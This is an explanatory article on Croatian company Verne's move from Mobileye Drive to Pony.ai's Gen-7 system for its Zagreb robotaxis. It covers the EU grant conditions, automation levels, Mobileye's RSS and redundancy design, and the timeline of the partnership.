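# Verne's change from Mobileye to Pony.ai technology for its Zagreb robotaxis

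## Verne and the parts of a robotaxi service

Verne is a Croatian company that runs robotaxis, taxis that drive themselves, in Zagreb. It designed its own two-seat car around Mobileye Drive, a driving system from the Israeli company Mobileye, but the service it opened in April 2026 uses a different car, the Arcfox Alpha T5, and a different driving system, Gen-7, from the Chinese company Pony.ai. The difference became public on 26 March 2026, when Verne, Pony.ai and the ride-hailing company Uber announced the Zagreb service together. Neither Mobileye nor the two-seat car came up in their press release, as an industry newsletter pointed out that week in The Road to Autonomy's *Verne, Pony AI and Uber, A Marriage of Convenience?*

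### The jobs in a robotaxi service

A robotaxi service needs a car, a driving system, somebody to look after the fleet, a way for passengers to book, and permission to operate on public roads. The driving system consists of the sensors, computer, software and maps that together drive the car without a human. One company could do everything, but different companies can share the work because the parts interact in only a few ways. The driving system works out where the car should go and sends it electronic commands to steer, brake and accelerate, so a carmaker can build a suitable car and leave the driving software to another company. The booking app is even more separate from the driving, because it passes on only a pick-up point, a destination and a payment.

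The start-up news site behind The Recursive's *Will European Robotaxi Dream Survive Its Own Hype?* set out how the three companies divided the work in March 2026. With the carmaker added, the division looks like this:

| Job | What it involves | Who does it in Zagreb |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Building the car | BAIC, the Chinese maker of the Arcfox Alpha T5 |
| Driving system | Driving the car without a human | Pony.ai, with Gen-7 |
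| Fleet operation | Owning the cars and keeping them on the road | Verne |
| Booking app | Taking orders and payments | Verne and Uber, each through its own app |
| Regulatory approval | Getting the car and the service past the authorities | Verne |

Under the 2024 plan, Verne would also have supplied the car. That is the only role it has given up in the Zagreb service, in which Mobileye has no role.

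Croatian law also separates several of these roles. Croatia rewrote most of its rules in late 2024 and January 2025, and the European Commission's *Positive preliminary assessment of the satisfactory fulfilment of milestones and targets* (2025) reviews the changes. The owner of a fully automated vehicle must be a legal entity, register the vehicle in Croatia and intend it for public transport. The owner is liable for traffic offences under certain conditions. Separate rules cover the carrier, which provides the rides; the on-board operator, who sits in the car; and the remote intervention operator, who steps in from elsewhere.

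Both the car and the service need approval. The Office of Metrology certifies individual new vehicles that have no EU type approval. A committee from several public bodies and the local authorities tests the service in real conditions, using a registered model of car, with the manufacturer present. The committee tests the app, the choice of pick-up points, the data link to the remote operator and the handling of incidents. Whoever seeks approval for a service has to vouch for other firms' work, so a new car or driving system means new dealings with the authorities as well as with suppliers.

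### Level 4, Level 5 and the safety operator

Engineers grade automation from Level 0, where a human does all the driving, to Level 5. Only the top two levels matter for Verne.

Level 4 automation needs no human driver, but only within set areas and conditions. For example, a Level 4 taxi can carry a passenger across a city centre that its makers have mapped, but does not serve a mountain village outside that area. Domus' *Rimac to launch the Verne self-driving robotaxi in Europe in 2026* (2024) describes Verne's car as a Level 4 two-seater with Mobileye's system and no steering wheel.

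Level 5 automation could drive anywhere and in any conditions a human could. A Level 5 taxi would also accept the mountain trip, even in snow and on an unmapped forest road, if a human driver could manage it. The step up from Level 4 is very large because a Level 4 company can leave out difficult streets. Simmonds (2025), in *Robotaxis to Drive on Zagreb's Roads Next Year?*, called Level 5 the "holy grail" of the car industry and noted that no such vehicle existed anywhere.

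A safety operator is a trained person in the car who can take over from the driving system, for example by braking if the robotaxi fails to slow down for a tram. Companies commonly put one on board while they test a Level 4 system, and sometimes keep one there after passengers start paying. In the car Verne designed, a safety operator would take up one of the two seats and would need some other way to control the car, because it has no steering wheel or pedals.

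### The companies

Verne was called Project 3 Mobility until June 2024. Its best-known co-founder is Mate Rimac, who also founded Rimac Automobili, the maker of the Nevera electric supercar. Another co-founder, Marko Pejković, was its chief executive when it signed with Mobileye.

Mobileye became known for camera systems that help human drivers, but its Mobileye Drive system aims to replace the driver at Level 4. In February 2024, Project 3 Mobility announced that it would explore a service using this system, to open in Zagreb in 2026, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *P3, Mobileye to cooperate on autonomous vehicles testing planned in Zagreb* (2024).

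Pony.ai develops driving systems and runs robotaxis in Chinese cities, including Guangzhou and Shenzhen. The Road to Autonomy put the company's fleet at 1,446 cars in March 2026, with a target of 3,000 in more than 20 cities by the end of the year.

Uber contributes its app and the app's existing users. It has similar arrangements elsewhere, for instance with the driving-system companies Avride and May Mobility in Dallas. In the March 2026 announcement, Uber also said it intended to invest in Verne.

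### From 2019 to the end of 2023

The company dates from 2019, but its plans became widely known only in 2021, as part of Croatia's recovery plan (NPOO, by its Croatian initials), a list of reforms and investments that the EU agreed to pay for after the pandemic. Local media described an electric car with Level 5 automation that would navigate using artificial intelligence, cameras and sensors, and reported that a prototype already existed, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Rimac is developing urban mobility ecosystem with autonomous electric cars for Zagreb*. The outlet's summary of the recovery plan put the project's total value at 453 million euros. The company planned a mobility centre near a student dormitory in Zagreb, where it would maintain the cars and introduce the public to the technology.

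On 8 July 2021 the European Commission approved Croatia's plan. Rimac Automobili expected 200 million euros from it, according to IntelliNews' *EU to grant Croatia's Rimac Automobili €200mn to develop driverless taxi*. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, visited the company's headquarters outside Zagreb that year, and Mate Rimac said the idea was that "in 2024 we launch that autonomous vehicle on Zagreb's streets", according to Total Croatia News' *Rimac*. He added that hundreds of millions would be lost if the project failed.

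Later accounts, including those in The Recursive and The Road to Autonomy, describe this as a promise of Level 5 taxis without a steering wheel or pedals by 2024. In the remarks that Total Croatia News quoted, Rimac spoke of an objective and mentioned no level. The Level 5 detail came from press accounts of the plan. The later version is a fair summary of the two combined, though a little firmer than what Rimac said.

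In a 2021 statement, the basis of Just Auto's *Croatian robotaxi project wins EU grant*, the company said the phase before any commercial service would cost 450 million euros. It also said it was negotiating with 20 cities in Europe and the Middle East, and that Zagreb would go first, in 2024.

In July 2021, the Council of the EU (2021) set the conditions for Croatia's funding, including a deadline of 31 March 2026 for the robotaxi investment. Rimac aimed to have its robotaxis on the road about two years before that deadline.

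He also hoped to show the car to the public at the start of 2022, but the unveiling came in June 2024. Pejković said in February 2024 that the company had spent the past year on the EU's approval procedure and on finding private capital, as quoted in Balkan Green Energy News' *Project 3 Mobility secures EUR 100 million for autonomous electric robotaxi*. The Recursive describes 2023 as a year of silence, with no infrastructure and no visible cars.

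Croatian law was not ready either. According to the European Commission, new insurance rules for autonomous vehicles took effect on 30 December 2023, but "automated road passenger transport" became a legal category only in December 2024. Even a finished robotaxi would have had trouble carrying paying passengers in Zagreb for most of 2024, the year Rimac had named.

### The grant and its conditions

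The grant involves three separate sets of terms, which accounts of it tend to confuse. The European Commission's State aid decision, SA.101759 (2023/N) of 25 May 2023, allowed Croatia to give the company public money. The Council's conditions set out what Croatia had to achieve to receive its own payments from the EU. A 2023 grant agreement sets out the company's obligations to the Croatian authorities.

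The fullest public account of the State aid decision is Lexxion's *A Research Project Based on Collaboration with a Research Organisation*, in which the State aid scholar Phedon Nicolaides quotes the decision paragraph by paragraph. The Commission capped the aid at 179,499,215 euros, or 45 to 50 per cent of the eligible research and development costs, which the published decision gives only as a range of 300 to 400 million euros. Without aid, the project was expected to lose 200 to 300 million euros in present value. Its expected return was about 5 per cent a year, below its cost of capital of 10 to 15 per cent, and the company had already sought money from several private equity and venture capital funds without success. The Commission concluded that the project would not go ahead without the grant.

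These sums left out other cities. The Croatian authorities told the Commission that the company had no concrete plans to launch elsewhere and could not plan a launch with any certainty. That seems inconsistent with the 2021 press statement about 20 cities, though the cautious business plan and the optimistic statement could both have been honest. To cover the chance of extra income, the Commission attached a profit clause. If the company's operating earnings (before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) exceed the business plan, it must pay Croatia 60 per cent of the difference. IntelliNews' *Croatia's robotaxi project faces scrutiny over €89.7mn EU funding* (2026) reports that Verne offered in September 2026 to return 89.7 million euros because of missed obligations, which are unrelated to this clause.

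The grant paid only for research and development, so the assembly line and depots needed other funding. The company's research partner was the University of Zagreb's Faculty of Electrical Engineering and Computing, and their joint results were to be free for others to use. According to the Council of the EU (2023), the phase the grant supported would end with a first complete prototype and the start of work on "verification prototypes", test cars with all the characteristics of the final vehicle.

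Croatia's own targets went further than that. It had to show:

- 60 verification prototypes by the first quarter of 2025, a date that had already slipped by a year
- finished cars by the end of 2025, with large sliding doors and room for a wheelchair in the luggage compartment
- 50,000 free rides for people with disabilities or with difficulty using other public transport, by the first quarter of 2026.

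A later version, the Council of the EU's *Revised Annex to the Council Implementing Decision* (2025), relaxed some of these requirements. A signed agreement to issue the vouchers was now enough, but the annex still required a functioning transport service with fully autonomous cars.

In its State aid decision, the Commission reasoned that the research phase was necessary "to develop the level 5 fully autonomous electric vehicle" and accepted Croatia's word that no similar project existed. The Council did not specify a level. Its conditions require a car that performs all driving functions without help from a driver, which a Level 4 car also does inside its own area. Simmonds, drawing on Croatian press reports, wrote in December 2025 that the contract called for the "fifth level of autonomy" and for 50 to 100 such cars in Zagreb. When the Croatian Vehicle Centre checked the 60 prototypes in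 2025, it did not test the driving system, so the check could not show what level the cars had reached.

When Verne chose Mobileye Drive, a Level 4 system, it was already one level short of the Level 5 automation in the State aid decision. Pony.ai's system is also Level 4, so the switch did not close that gap.

The decision scheduled the research spending for 2023 to 2025. The grant agreement set the completion date as 31 March 2026, the same date the Council had given in 2021, and Croatia's transport ministry later moved it to 31 August, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Verne launches Europe's first commercial robotaxi service in Croatia* (2026).

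### Whether the driving system had to be home-made

The Road to Autonomy makes a much stronger claim about the conditions of the EU funding. By its account, a central condition was that the driving system would be "a homegrown European invention", so the 2024 deal with Mobileye undid what had won the money. The Recursive comes close to this claim, listing the driving technology that Verne decided to buy from outside among the main things that had secured the funds.

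The published terms do not support this. Lexxion lists contract research among the costs the grant could cover, along with knowledge and patents that the company bought or licensed from outside at market terms. Covering these costs would make little sense if everything had to come from the company's own engineers. The aid also did not depend on the use of national products, equipment or services, a condition that EU rules treat as a reason to refuse aid. This excludes a Croatian-only requirement but not a European one, though the long passages that Nicolaides quotes do not mention a European one.

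The wording of the 60-prototype target supports the same conclusion. The Council of the EU required the vehicle platform and batteries to be developed, but the driving systems only to be tested. A company could meet the driving-system requirement by testing a system from Mobileye or Pony.ai.

The Road to Autonomy cites no clause from the grant agreement between Croatia and the company, which could be stricter than the State aid decision that allowed it. The one passage it quotes is from the State aid decision and concerns a Level 5 vehicle and a new transport service, not who should write the software. Even a requirement for European software would do little to explain the change of supplier, since Mobileye is no more European than Pony.ai.

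The complaint still has some merit. The Commission justified the aid by the risk of research "going beyond the global State of the art", and for a self-driving car much of that risk lies in the driving system. A company that buys the system takes on less of the risk, which gives reason to question whether the public got the research it paid for, even if Verne broke no rule.

The Recursive gives the condition as "a fifth-generation autonomous driving system", almost certainly a mistake for Level 5, which the same article later explains correctly. A level grades how much of the driving a system can do and where, while a generation is a manufacturer's count of its own versions. Gen-7 is the seventh system Pony.ai has produced. It is a Level 4 system, one level below the Commission's condition, although the article's wording would suggest that it exceeds the requirement.

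## The Mobileye partnership of 2024

On 13 February 2024, Mobileye and Project 3 Mobility announced a collaboration "to explore a new mobility service" that would use Mobileye Drive (Mobileye, 2024). They aimed to start testing the system on Zagreb's streets that year and to open the service there in 2026. Project 3 Mobility would develop the electric car, the supporting infrastructure and the booking platform, and Mobileye's technology would drive the car.

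Project 3 Mobility also said it had signed agreements with nine cities in the EU, the UK and the Gulf and planned to add 30 more, although the State aid decision nine months earlier had been based on Zagreb alone. To open in dozens of cities, the company needed a driving system that it could extend to new cities at low cost, and Mobileye marketed its system as able to do this.

On 26 June 2024, the company unveiled its car and its new name, Verne. Mobileye (2024) wrote that day that the two firms had been cooperating "for the past several years". It repeated that Mobileye Drive could handle different places, road types, weather and local driving styles, but this time added "within its operational design domains", the set areas and conditions to which any Level 4 system is limited.

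### How firm the commitment was

Verne had clearly chosen Mobileye as its supplier. The February announcement used the word "explore" for the service, but both statements said that Mobileye Drive "will be integrated" into the car. Pejković called the collaboration a cornerstone of his company's vision, or its "foundation" in the version that Total Croatia News carried.

Neither statement mentions an order, a number of systems, a price, a delivery date or exclusivity. Companies often keep such terms private, so a contract may have contained them. Balkan Green Energy News's early 2024 list of investors included Kia, Rimac Group and the Croatian IT company Infinum, but not Mobileye. The public evidence therefore shows a declared intention to use Mobileye's system, but no purchase or shareholding.

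Mobileye Drive was still unfinished. Mobileye's *Product Portfolio* for 2024 gave 2025 as the start of production, but warned readers not to rely unduly on such projections. Mobileye appears to have missed similar targets before. In 2021 it planned to open driverless ride-hailing in Tel Aviv and Munich the following year, according to Intel's *Mobileye Moves from the Garage to the Streets*. Verne was designing a new car around a new driving system, and a delay to either would hold up the service.

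The evidence supports saying that Mobileye supplied the driving system for Verne's two-seat car when Verne first showed it, but not that Mobileye was Verne's partner from the start. Verne dates from 2019, and the two firms first announced their collaboration in 2024. The June 2024 account puts its start "several years" earlier, which would normally mean 2021 or 2022, though the phrase is loose enough to cover an earlier date. In March 2024, Lider's *Project 3 Mobility launches the first phase of testing on public roads* (2024) described the two as having "recently partnered", which fits the date of the announcement better than the June account does.

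If the June account is right, Verne was already working with the supplier of a Level 4 system while the Commission was reviewing the company's grant for a Level 5 vehicle. That does not prove that Verne had chosen Mobileye Drive by then.

### How Mobileye Drive works

The 2024 version of Mobileye Drive had these main parts:

| Part | Job |
|---|---|
| 13 cameras | See lanes, signs, traffic lights and road users in detail |
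| Imaging radars around the car | Measure distance and speed with radio waves, including in poor light and bad weather |
| 3 lidars | Measure distance and shape with laser light |
| 4 EyeQ6 High chips | Run the software |
| REM map | Provides the layout of the road in advance |
| RSS rules | Set the limits within which the car may drive |

Mobileye designed its EyeQ family of chips for low-power image processing. The newer system needed half as many chips as the 2021 vehicle, which used eight from the previous generation.

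Many self-driving cars combine the data from all their sensors into one picture of the surroundings, known as a world model. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes a system with two separate channels, in which the cameras build one complete world model and the radars and lidars build another. To check that each channel could work alone, Mobileye ran one fleet of test cars with only cameras and another with only radar and lidar. The finished product relies mainly on the camera channel and uses the other as a backup.

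The planning software then chooses what to do. Mobileye's approach goes back to *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua. All three worked for the company, and Amnon Shashua is its founder and chief executive. The paper's planner picks from about 10,000 manoeuvres that a driving instructor would recognise, such as overtaking a particular car or staying two seconds behind it. Each plan covers about ten seconds, but the planner chooses again every tenth of a second because other drivers may do something unexpected.

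The system also has to settle disagreements between its parts. For yes-or-no questions, such as whether a situation is dangerous, the 2017 design takes a majority vote of three subsystems. A vote may fail when there are more than two answers, because one subsystem could propose turning left, another turning right and another going straight on. For these cases Mobileye describes a method called Primary-Guardian-Fallback. The Primary proposes a path and the Guardian checks it. If the Guardian rejects the path, the car follows the Fallback's path instead.

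The result can be wrong only if at least two of the three fail. The car follows a bad path from the Primary if the Guardian fails to reject it. If the Guardian rejects the path, rightly or wrongly, the car is still safe unless the Fallback fails too. If the parts fail independently, each with probability $\varepsilon$, the chance of a wrong result is at most about $3\varepsilon^2$, which agrees with the theorem in Mobileye's slides. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which switches to a safe fallback path if at least two sensor channels detect a breach of the safety limits.

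### Crowdsourced maps

Road Experience Management (REM) is Mobileye's method of making maps. Ordinary cars with Mobileye cameras recognise lane markings, kerbs, poles and traffic lights as they drive. They send short descriptions of these objects to a central server, which combines them into a map. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues contrasted this with maps made from lidar scans, which take up far more data and go out of date because few cars carry a lidar to update them.

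The map shows junctions and exits before the car's sensors can detect them, and it provides a second source for fixed features such as lanes. It also helps the car estimate distance from camera images, which are flat. Once the car knows its position on a three-dimensional map of the lanes, it can work out where on the road another vehicle is.

This was the main technical reason to expect Mobileye Drive to spread easily to other cities, since cars already on the road there could do much of the mapping. Zagreb still needed its own mapping campaign. Lider reported in March 2024 that the first phase of road testing consisted of mapping, and expected it to last at least two years, which left very little time before a 2026 launch.

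### RSS and the safe following distance

Mobileye treats seeing and deciding as different safety problems. Engineers can count the system's mistakes in seeing, because there either is a car ahead or there isn't. Deciding whether to pull out in front of an approaching car is partly a matter of judgement. On a narrow street lined with parked cars, the safest robotaxi would crawl along in case a child ran out, but it would block traffic. Society accepts some risk in return for getting around, and a driving system needs a precise definition of which risks are acceptable.

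RSS, or Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, is Mobileye's proposal for one. It turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

- Do not hit the car in front.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not insist on right of way if another driver fails to give it.
- Take care where visibility is limited.
- Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

For the rule about the car in front, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculated the smallest safe gap. They assumed that the front car suddenly brakes hard and that the rear car, before it reacts, is still accelerating:

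$$d_{\min}=\max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right\}$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the rear car's response time, and $a$ is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or more, and the front car brakes at $b_{\max}$ or less. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

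Suppose both cars are travelling through Zagreb at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). As illustrative values, take a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s², a minimum braking rate of 4 m/s² for the rear car and a maximum of 8 m/s² for the front car. The safe gap is then:

$$5+0.25+15.125-6.25=14.125\text{ metres}$$

With a response time of one second, the minimum gap grows to 22.75 metres, so a car whose computer reacts quickly can follow more closely. If the gap falls below the minimum, RSS defines the situation as dangerous and requires a "proper response". After the response time, the rear car must brake at the minimum rate or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped.

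The 2017 paper contains a proof that a rear car following these rules will never hit the front one, but the proof depends on the chosen values. If the front car in the example braked at 10 m/s² rather than 8, the safe gap would be 15.375 metres, and a rear car that kept only 14.125 could hit it. A designer could cover every possible case by assuming the front car might stop instantly, but the gap would then be 20.375 metres even in slow city traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to choose the values, with different ones for wet or icy roads.

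Mobileye's stated goal is that its cars' decisions should never cause a crash. An independent introduction, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), makes the more modest claim that RSS breaks safety down into conditions engineers can check, more than it tells a car how to drive. One of those conditions is that the car knows where the other vehicles are and how fast they are moving, so even a perfect rule about following distance cannot help if the system has not detected the car in front.

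### Why two channels might be safer

Mobileye's two sensing channels are meant to make such a mistake extremely rare. Shashua compared them to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone, which are unlikely to crash at the same time.

Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, put numbers on the idea. Jack Weast worked for Intel, Mobileye's owner, so this is the company's side of the case. Suppose each channel makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours of driving, a probability of $10^{-4}$ in any one hour. If the errors are independent, the chance that both channels fail in the same hour is:

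$$10^{-4}\times10^{-4}=10^{-8}$$

That is one joint failure in 100 million hours. Weast gives 50,000 hours as the average time between injury crashes caused by a human driver, which would make the combined system 2,000 times better. (He writes 10,000 times, but this does not follow from his own figures.)

Testing also becomes much easier. To establish a failure rate with 95 per cent confidence, a tester must run the system for about three times the average interval between failures without a failure. For a single system that fails once in 100 million hours, this means 300 million hours, or 15 billion kilometres at 50 km/h. Each of the two channels needs only 30,000 hours, or 1.5 million kilometres. These figures match the claim in Mobileye's *True Redundancy* that its approach needs tens of thousands of hours of data where others need hundreds of millions. The tests can also use recorded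 data, and updating one channel does not require an impractical amount of repeat driving.

All of this rests on independence, and Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, showed how quickly the benefit shrinks without it. If each channel fails with probability $p$ and the correlation between their failures is $r$, the probability of a joint failure is approximately:

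$$p_{\text{both}}\approx rp+p^2$$

A correlation of 0 means that a failure in one channel makes a failure in the other no more likely, and a correlation of 1 means that they always fail together. For two channels that each fail once in 10,000 hours, the formula gives:

| Correlation | Average time between joint failures |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 million hours |
| 0.0001 | 50 million hours |
| 0.01 | About 1 million hours |
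| 0.1 | About 100,000 hours |
| 0.5 | About 20,000 hours |

In this example, a correlation of 0.01, which would be negligible in most fields, removes 99 per cent of the gain. At 0.5, the second channel only doubles the time between failures.

Mobileye's engineers knew that perfect independence was unlikely. The 2017 paper assumes only that joint failures are at most a constant $c$ times as frequent as they would be under independence. In Gottschalk and colleagues' terms, $c$ equals $1+r/p$, so a correlation of 0.01 in the example above makes $c$ 101. The assumption is helpful only if $c$ is small. To support it, the paper argues that bad weather affects cameras but not radar, while stray metal objects confuse radar but not cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but a camera would tend to miss an object and a lidar to report one that is not there.

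Gottschalk and colleagues tested independence on a much simpler task. They trained pairs of neural networks to recognise handwritten letters or small photographs and found correlations of 0.57 to 0.74 between their errors. Training the two networks on separate data lowered the correlation, but giving them different designs made almost no difference. Showing the networks a three-dimensional digit from different angles, to imitate different sensors, helped more, but the errors were still not independent. The researchers warned that these results do not carry over directly to cameras, radar and lidar, which differ far more than two views of a digit.

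Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that showing the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. Mobileye can avoid the hundreds of millions of hours of testing only by relying on physical arguments for independence instead of measuring it to the required precision.

Both channels could also fail together in specific ways. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) lists fog, rain and snow among the causes of problems with cameras and lidar. In such weather, Mobileye's second channel would have to rely on its radars while the first was also impaired. The paper puts combined faults in a separate category and notes that earlier studies considered them only marginally. Traffic lights are a different problem, because reading their colour requires a camera. In 2018 a Mobileye demonstration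 car drove through a red light in front of Israeli television journalists, as reported in MacSurfer's *Intel's Mobileye wants to dominate driverless cars*, and it is hard to see how radar or lidar could have caught that error.

Two channels still make sense as a design, because if mud covers a camera, a car that can drive on radar and lidar is much better off than one that cannot. The weak part of Mobileye's argument is its claim about testing, which would have mattered to anyone who had to convince the Croatian authorities that the car was safe. The industry had not even settled how safe was safe enough, as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) acknowledged that November in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*.

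### The car Verne unveiled

The car that was to carry this system had two seats, so a family of four would need two cars. Adriano Mudri, Verne's co-founder and chief designer, said that nine out of ten rides carry one or two people, so a two-seater could serve most trips and still be compact (The Auto Channel, 2024). He claimed it had more interior space than a Rolls-Royce.

Verne left out the steering wheel, the pedals and the usual dashboard. The car instead had 17 speakers and a 43-inch display for films and journey information. Passengers could set the temperature and lighting from the app before the car arrived or during the ride.

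The robotaxi had one large sliding door on each side. Inverse noted that the doors slid forwards, which let passengers step in and sit down without ducking around a hinged door. Mudri explained that sliding doors do not get in the way of traffic. The doors also met one of the Council of the EU's conditions for Croatia's funding.

The car had a steep, wedge-shaped nose, and the designers made the sensors a visible part of its appearance, according to Gizmodo. They removed the side mirrors and windscreen wipers, since no driver would need them. This made the body more aerodynamic and easier to clean.

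Mobileye adapts its sensor positions to each vehicle. In the sample layout on its product page, two cameras face straight ahead, one with a wide view and one with a narrow view. Four more cover the front and rear sides, two face backwards, one is for traffic lights, and four short-range cameras cover the area close to the car. The total of 13 matches the 2024 specification, though the arrangement on Verne's car may have differed.

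Mobileye was to supply the computer, the driving software and the maps. It was probably also to supply the sensors, because its specification includes them in Mobileye Drive, and Automotive News Europe's *Rimac's Verne robotaxi to target Germany, U.K. after 2026 launch in Croatia* (2024) refers to Mobileye's "sensor suite". The June statement mentions the sensors alongside the Mobileye platform but doesn't make clear who would provide them. Verne was responsible for the rest of the car, including the body, cabin and electric platform, and for making Mobileye's equipment work in it.

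Verne needed the partnership more than Mobileye did. Mobileye advertised a system for almost any type of vehicle, and Volkswagen was already a customer. Verne's car had no controls for a human driver, so it could not carry passengers until a driving system was ready.

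## From the 2024 unveiling to the March 2026 deal without Mobileye

When Mate Rimac gave the signal at the unveiling on 26 June 2024, the car on the stage did not move. The Recursive later recalled that after a few uncomfortable minutes, a man in the front row stood up with a joystick, and others came out from behind the curtains to look around and inside the car. Many in the audience laughed. Online, Croatians revived a national idiom, "fog seller", for someone who sells promises.

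The joystick suggests that the man was supposed to drive the car remotely. If so, we can't judge Mobileye Drive by the failure, since the companies had so far only promised to fit it. The failure still embarrassed Verne, which was presenting a self-driving car developed partly with public money.

Reports of the unveiling treated Mobileye's role as settled. Schwarzer's *Robotaxi Rimac Verne* named Mobileye and Porsche as key partners, and SAFU's *Rimac Introduces Robotaxi* identified Mobileye Drive as the car's driving system. SAFU is the Croatian agency that contracts and checks EU-funded projects, including this one, so the agency overseeing the grant had publicly named an outside supplier's system.

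### Road tests with Mobileye's equipment

Verne had started mapping Zagreb's streets in March 2024, using ordinary commercial vehicles fitted with Mobileye sensors and driven entirely by humans. The drivers began in Novi Zagreb, in the south of the city, and worked through the other districts zone by zone, according to Lider. The cars recorded lane widths, road surfaces and traffic signs, which the engineers needed to calibrate the sensors and check the driving system.

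Pejković had given two years for the whole series of tests, though Lider assumed he meant mapping alone. The mapping took less time. *Rimac's Verne Robotaxis Begin Test Drives in Zagreb* (Simmonds, 2025), citing the business daily Poslovni dnevnik, reported that the company had mapped the entire city by the end of March 2025, driving 11,700 kilometres in more than 500 hours. That averages about 23 km/h, a normal speed for city traffic.

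Verne and Mobileye began testing the driving system in June 2024, the month of the unveiling. Self-driving test cars with safety operators drove through the city centre and Novi Zagreb and out to the airport, covering about 90 square kilometres. Simmonds does not name the model, but it was probably not the two-seat car, because the company had said in March 2024 that its test vehicles would not resemble the final one, and a safety operator needs controls that the two-seat car lacks.

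At the start of 2025, Verne added its booking app and fleet-monitoring software to the tests. Pejković said the company had developed both entirely in-house. He planned to add more cars to the tests that autumn, using private investors' money rather than the grant.

By March 2025, Verne and Mobileye had been testing self-driving cars in Zagreb for about nine months. The published figures cover the mapping and the test area of 90 square kilometres, but not the number of test cars, the distance they drove themselves or how often a safety operator had to take over. It is therefore unknown how well the cars drove or how close they were to doing without a safety operator.

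According to Verne, mapping and test drives began in 2024, and the mapping was complete by March 2025. Some later accounts have the dates wrong, including Lider's *Robotaxis Arrive in Europe in 2026* (2025), which gives the impression that both began that March.

### The factory at Lučko

Verne also began building a factory for the two-seat car. Construction started in February 2025 at Lučko, near Zagreb, according to The Next Web's *Uber, Pony.ai, and Rimac’s Verne announce Europe’s first commercial robotaxi service* (2026). By the end of March the builders had put up all the load-bearing columns and 95 per cent of the roof beams of the 28,500-square-metre building, Simmonds reported. Verne planned to create up to 400 jobs there and export the cars. Private investors paid for the factory.

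In March 2026, The Next Web still expected the factory to start operating that year. The factory is a much stronger commitment to Verne's own car than the road tests were to Mobileye, because Verne would have little use for a car factory of this size if it intended to buy all its robotaxis from other manufacturers.

### The 60 prototypes

The project also had to produce 60 verification prototypes of the two-seat car to meet Croatia's target. Each prototype was for testing particular parts, such as the brakes, sensors or in-car multimedia system. In March 2025 the first batch was going through approval and other cars were still being built. Pejković promised that an independent body would verify all 60 before Croatia asked the EU for the payment that depended on them.

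Croatia Week's *Zagreb set for robotaxi launch in 2026 as 60 prototypes tested* reported the company's announcement in late November that it had built and tested all 60 prototypes. Rimac published a video of the cars and said there were more than 60, at various stages of development. He said their uses included crash and wind-tunnel tests and tests of comfort, vibration, durability and energy consumption.

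*Rimac beats Tesla to the punch with the 60-strong Verne robotaxi fleet* (McDee, 2025) called the cars "finished prototypes" and a "real fleet of robotaxis", which goes well beyond Rimac's own description. A car built for crash tests needs the right structure but no working driving system, and it will not carry passengers afterwards.

Inspectors from the Croatian Vehicle Centre visited the company's temporary production site in Sveta Nedelja, outside Zagreb. They established that the prototypes existed and that certain tests had taken place, but did not carry out those tests themselves, according to Simmonds. Neither their check nor Rimac's description of the cars shows how many carried Mobileye's equipment, if any did.

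The prototypes mattered to Croatia's finances as well as Verne's because they were one of 17 targets for the country's eighth payment from the EU recovery fund, worth about 897 million euros. Simmonds opens by crediting Rimac with meeting the conditions for this payment, and a reader could easily think that Rimac's company would receive it. Verne had by then received 89.7 million euros, half of its grant, and more than 104 million from private investors.

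### When the companies last named each other

Mobileye's last known public mention of Verne as a partner was on 12 February 2026, six weeks before the deal with Pony.ai. The last known mention from Verne's side was in the 30 March 2025 report about the road tests, which called Mobileye Verne's "technology partner". The phrase is the reporter's and not a quotation from Pejković, but the article relies heavily on information from the company.

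| Date | Occasion | Supplier of the driving system named |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June 2024 | Unveiling of the two-seat car | Mobileye |
| 30 March 2025 | Report on the Zagreb road tests | Mobileye |
| Late November 2025 | Report on the prototypes and continuing road tests | None |
| 12 February 2026 | Mobileye's annual report | Mobileye |
| 26 March 2026 | Announcement of the Zagreb service | Pony.ai |

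The February mention comes from Mobileye's annual report, filed on *Form 10-K*. Mobileye wrote that it expected to install Mobileye Drive in purpose-built vehicles, and it named Verne as one of its "announced supply-side vehicle development partners", along with Volkswagen's commercial vehicle division, Volkswagen's subsidiary MOIA, Schaeffler and Holon. It listed transport operators such as Deutsche Bahn and Lyft separately, as customers. Mobileye therefore counted Verne as a company developing a car for its system, and the entry concerns the two-seat car more than the Zagreb taxi service.

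This is fairly weak evidence that the two were still working together. Companies often carry passages over from one annual report to the next, and "announced" remains accurate even if the partnership has since ended. Mobileye's chief executive and finance chief certified that the report contained no untrue statement of a material fact, but a small Croatian partner would hardly be material to a company with revenue of 1.9 billion dollars. The entry does show that Mobileye had not publicly dropped Verne by mid-February.

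By that time, Pony.ai's cars were probably already driving in Zagreb. EVwire's *Verne robotaxi service public in Zagreb with 10 robotaxis* quotes Pejković as saying, when the service opened on 8 April 2026, that there was a "big difference" compared with four or five months earlier, "when we started testing here in Zagreb". He most likely meant the tests with Pony.ai, since those with Mobileye had started almost two years before. That would put the start of Pony.ai's tests in November or early December 2025, about the time Rimac was showing the 60 prototypes to the public. Croatia Week mentioned continuous tests of self-driving systems in Zagreb that November, but these could have involved Mobileye's equipment, Pony.ai's or both.

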